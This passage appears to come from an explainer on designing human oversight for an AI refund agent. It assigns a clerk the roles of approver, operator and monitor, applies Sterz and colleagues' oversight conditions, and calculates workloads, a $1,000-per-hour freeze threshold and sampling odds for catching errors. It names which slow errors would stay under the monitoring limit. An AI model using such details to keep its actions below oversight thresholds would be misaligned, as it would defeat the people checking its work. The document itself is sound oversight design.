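| With what information? | The order and the delivery record | The same, plus the customer's message, photos and the rule that applies | The same, plus proof of identity and recent account changes | The customer's message and the rule, with the agent's reasons hidden until the clerk has formed a view |
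| What if nobody answers? | Does not apply, because the agent pays without asking | No payment, and the request goes to the team lead | No payment, and the customer is told why | The agent pays up to $100 and sends larger cases to the team lead |

The clerk is an approver for large refunds and refusals, an operator for refunds to a different card, and a monitor for small refunds. The last row gives each action its own default for when the clerk doesn't respond. A large refund doesn't go out, because the shop might never get the money back. A small refusal doesn't go out either, so an understaffed shop loses some money instead of wrongly turning customers away.

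The approvals fit into a working day. If 40 large refunds take three minutes each, five refunds to a different card take ten minutes each, and 15 refusals take four minutes each, the total is 3 hours and 50 minutes.

The takeover row is adequate only for a short breakdown. At four minutes per request, the clerk can handle 120 of the 400 that arrive each day. The wait grows by 0.7 days (1 − 120/400) for each day the agent is down, so it passes three days during the fifth. The shop should arrange extra staff before then. It could also let customers flag urgent cases, which the clerk would handle first.

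### Repairing a cell that fails

In the weakest cell, the clerk is responsible for noticing problems with small refunds by watching a live list. This arrangement fails all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

| Condition | Why the first draft fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The money leaves before the clerk can object | Small refunds go out once a day, at 11 a.m., and the clerk can cancel them before then |
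| Epistemic access | The list shows names and amounts but no reasons | The clerk reads the full files of 20 refunds chosen at random |
| Self-control | A payment appears about every four minutes, day and night, while the clerk is busy or at home | The clerk reviews the sample in one sitting at nine, and software watches the total at all hours |
| Fitting intentions | The shop rewards the clerk only for speed | The shop sets aside an hour for the review and gives credit for errors found |

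The repaired cell has two monitors with separate duties. Software must detect sudden surges, and it freezes small refunds if the agent approves more than $1,000 of them within any 60 minutes. The clerk must notice slower errors, but only in the sample. The shop should tell the clerk in writing that nobody expects them to watch small refunds at other times.

Suppose small refunds average $25 each and total about $350 an hour. At 6 p.m., the agent misreads a new returns policy and starts approving 30 extra refunds an hour, at $40 each. Under the first draft, the shop would lose $18,000 by the time the clerk arrived at 9 the next morning. After the repair, the software freezes small refunds in about half an hour, when the agent has wrongly approved around $650 and paid none of it. Nobody has to be woken, because the customers can wait until morning. The shop would need to raise the limit before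 a busy sale, or ordinary demand would trigger the freeze.

A slower error could stay under the limit. If the agent wrongly approved five refunds an hour, about 26% of the small refunds would be wrong. If the clerk recognises 60% of the wrong refunds they read, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 20 is 1 − (1 − 0.26 × 0.6)²⁰, or 97%. If only 2% were wrong, the chance would be 21% on any one day and 70% over five days. An error that small would cost about $170 a day, which the shop may decide to accept. The 60% is a guess, but the shop could measure the real figure by planting wrong refunds in the sample.

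The shop should review the whole table whenever the agent or its limits change. If the shop later let the agent pay up to $300 without asking, the clerk might have far fewer payments to approve. The clerk would then have more time to review samples, but less practice at the decisions they would have to make if the agent stopped.
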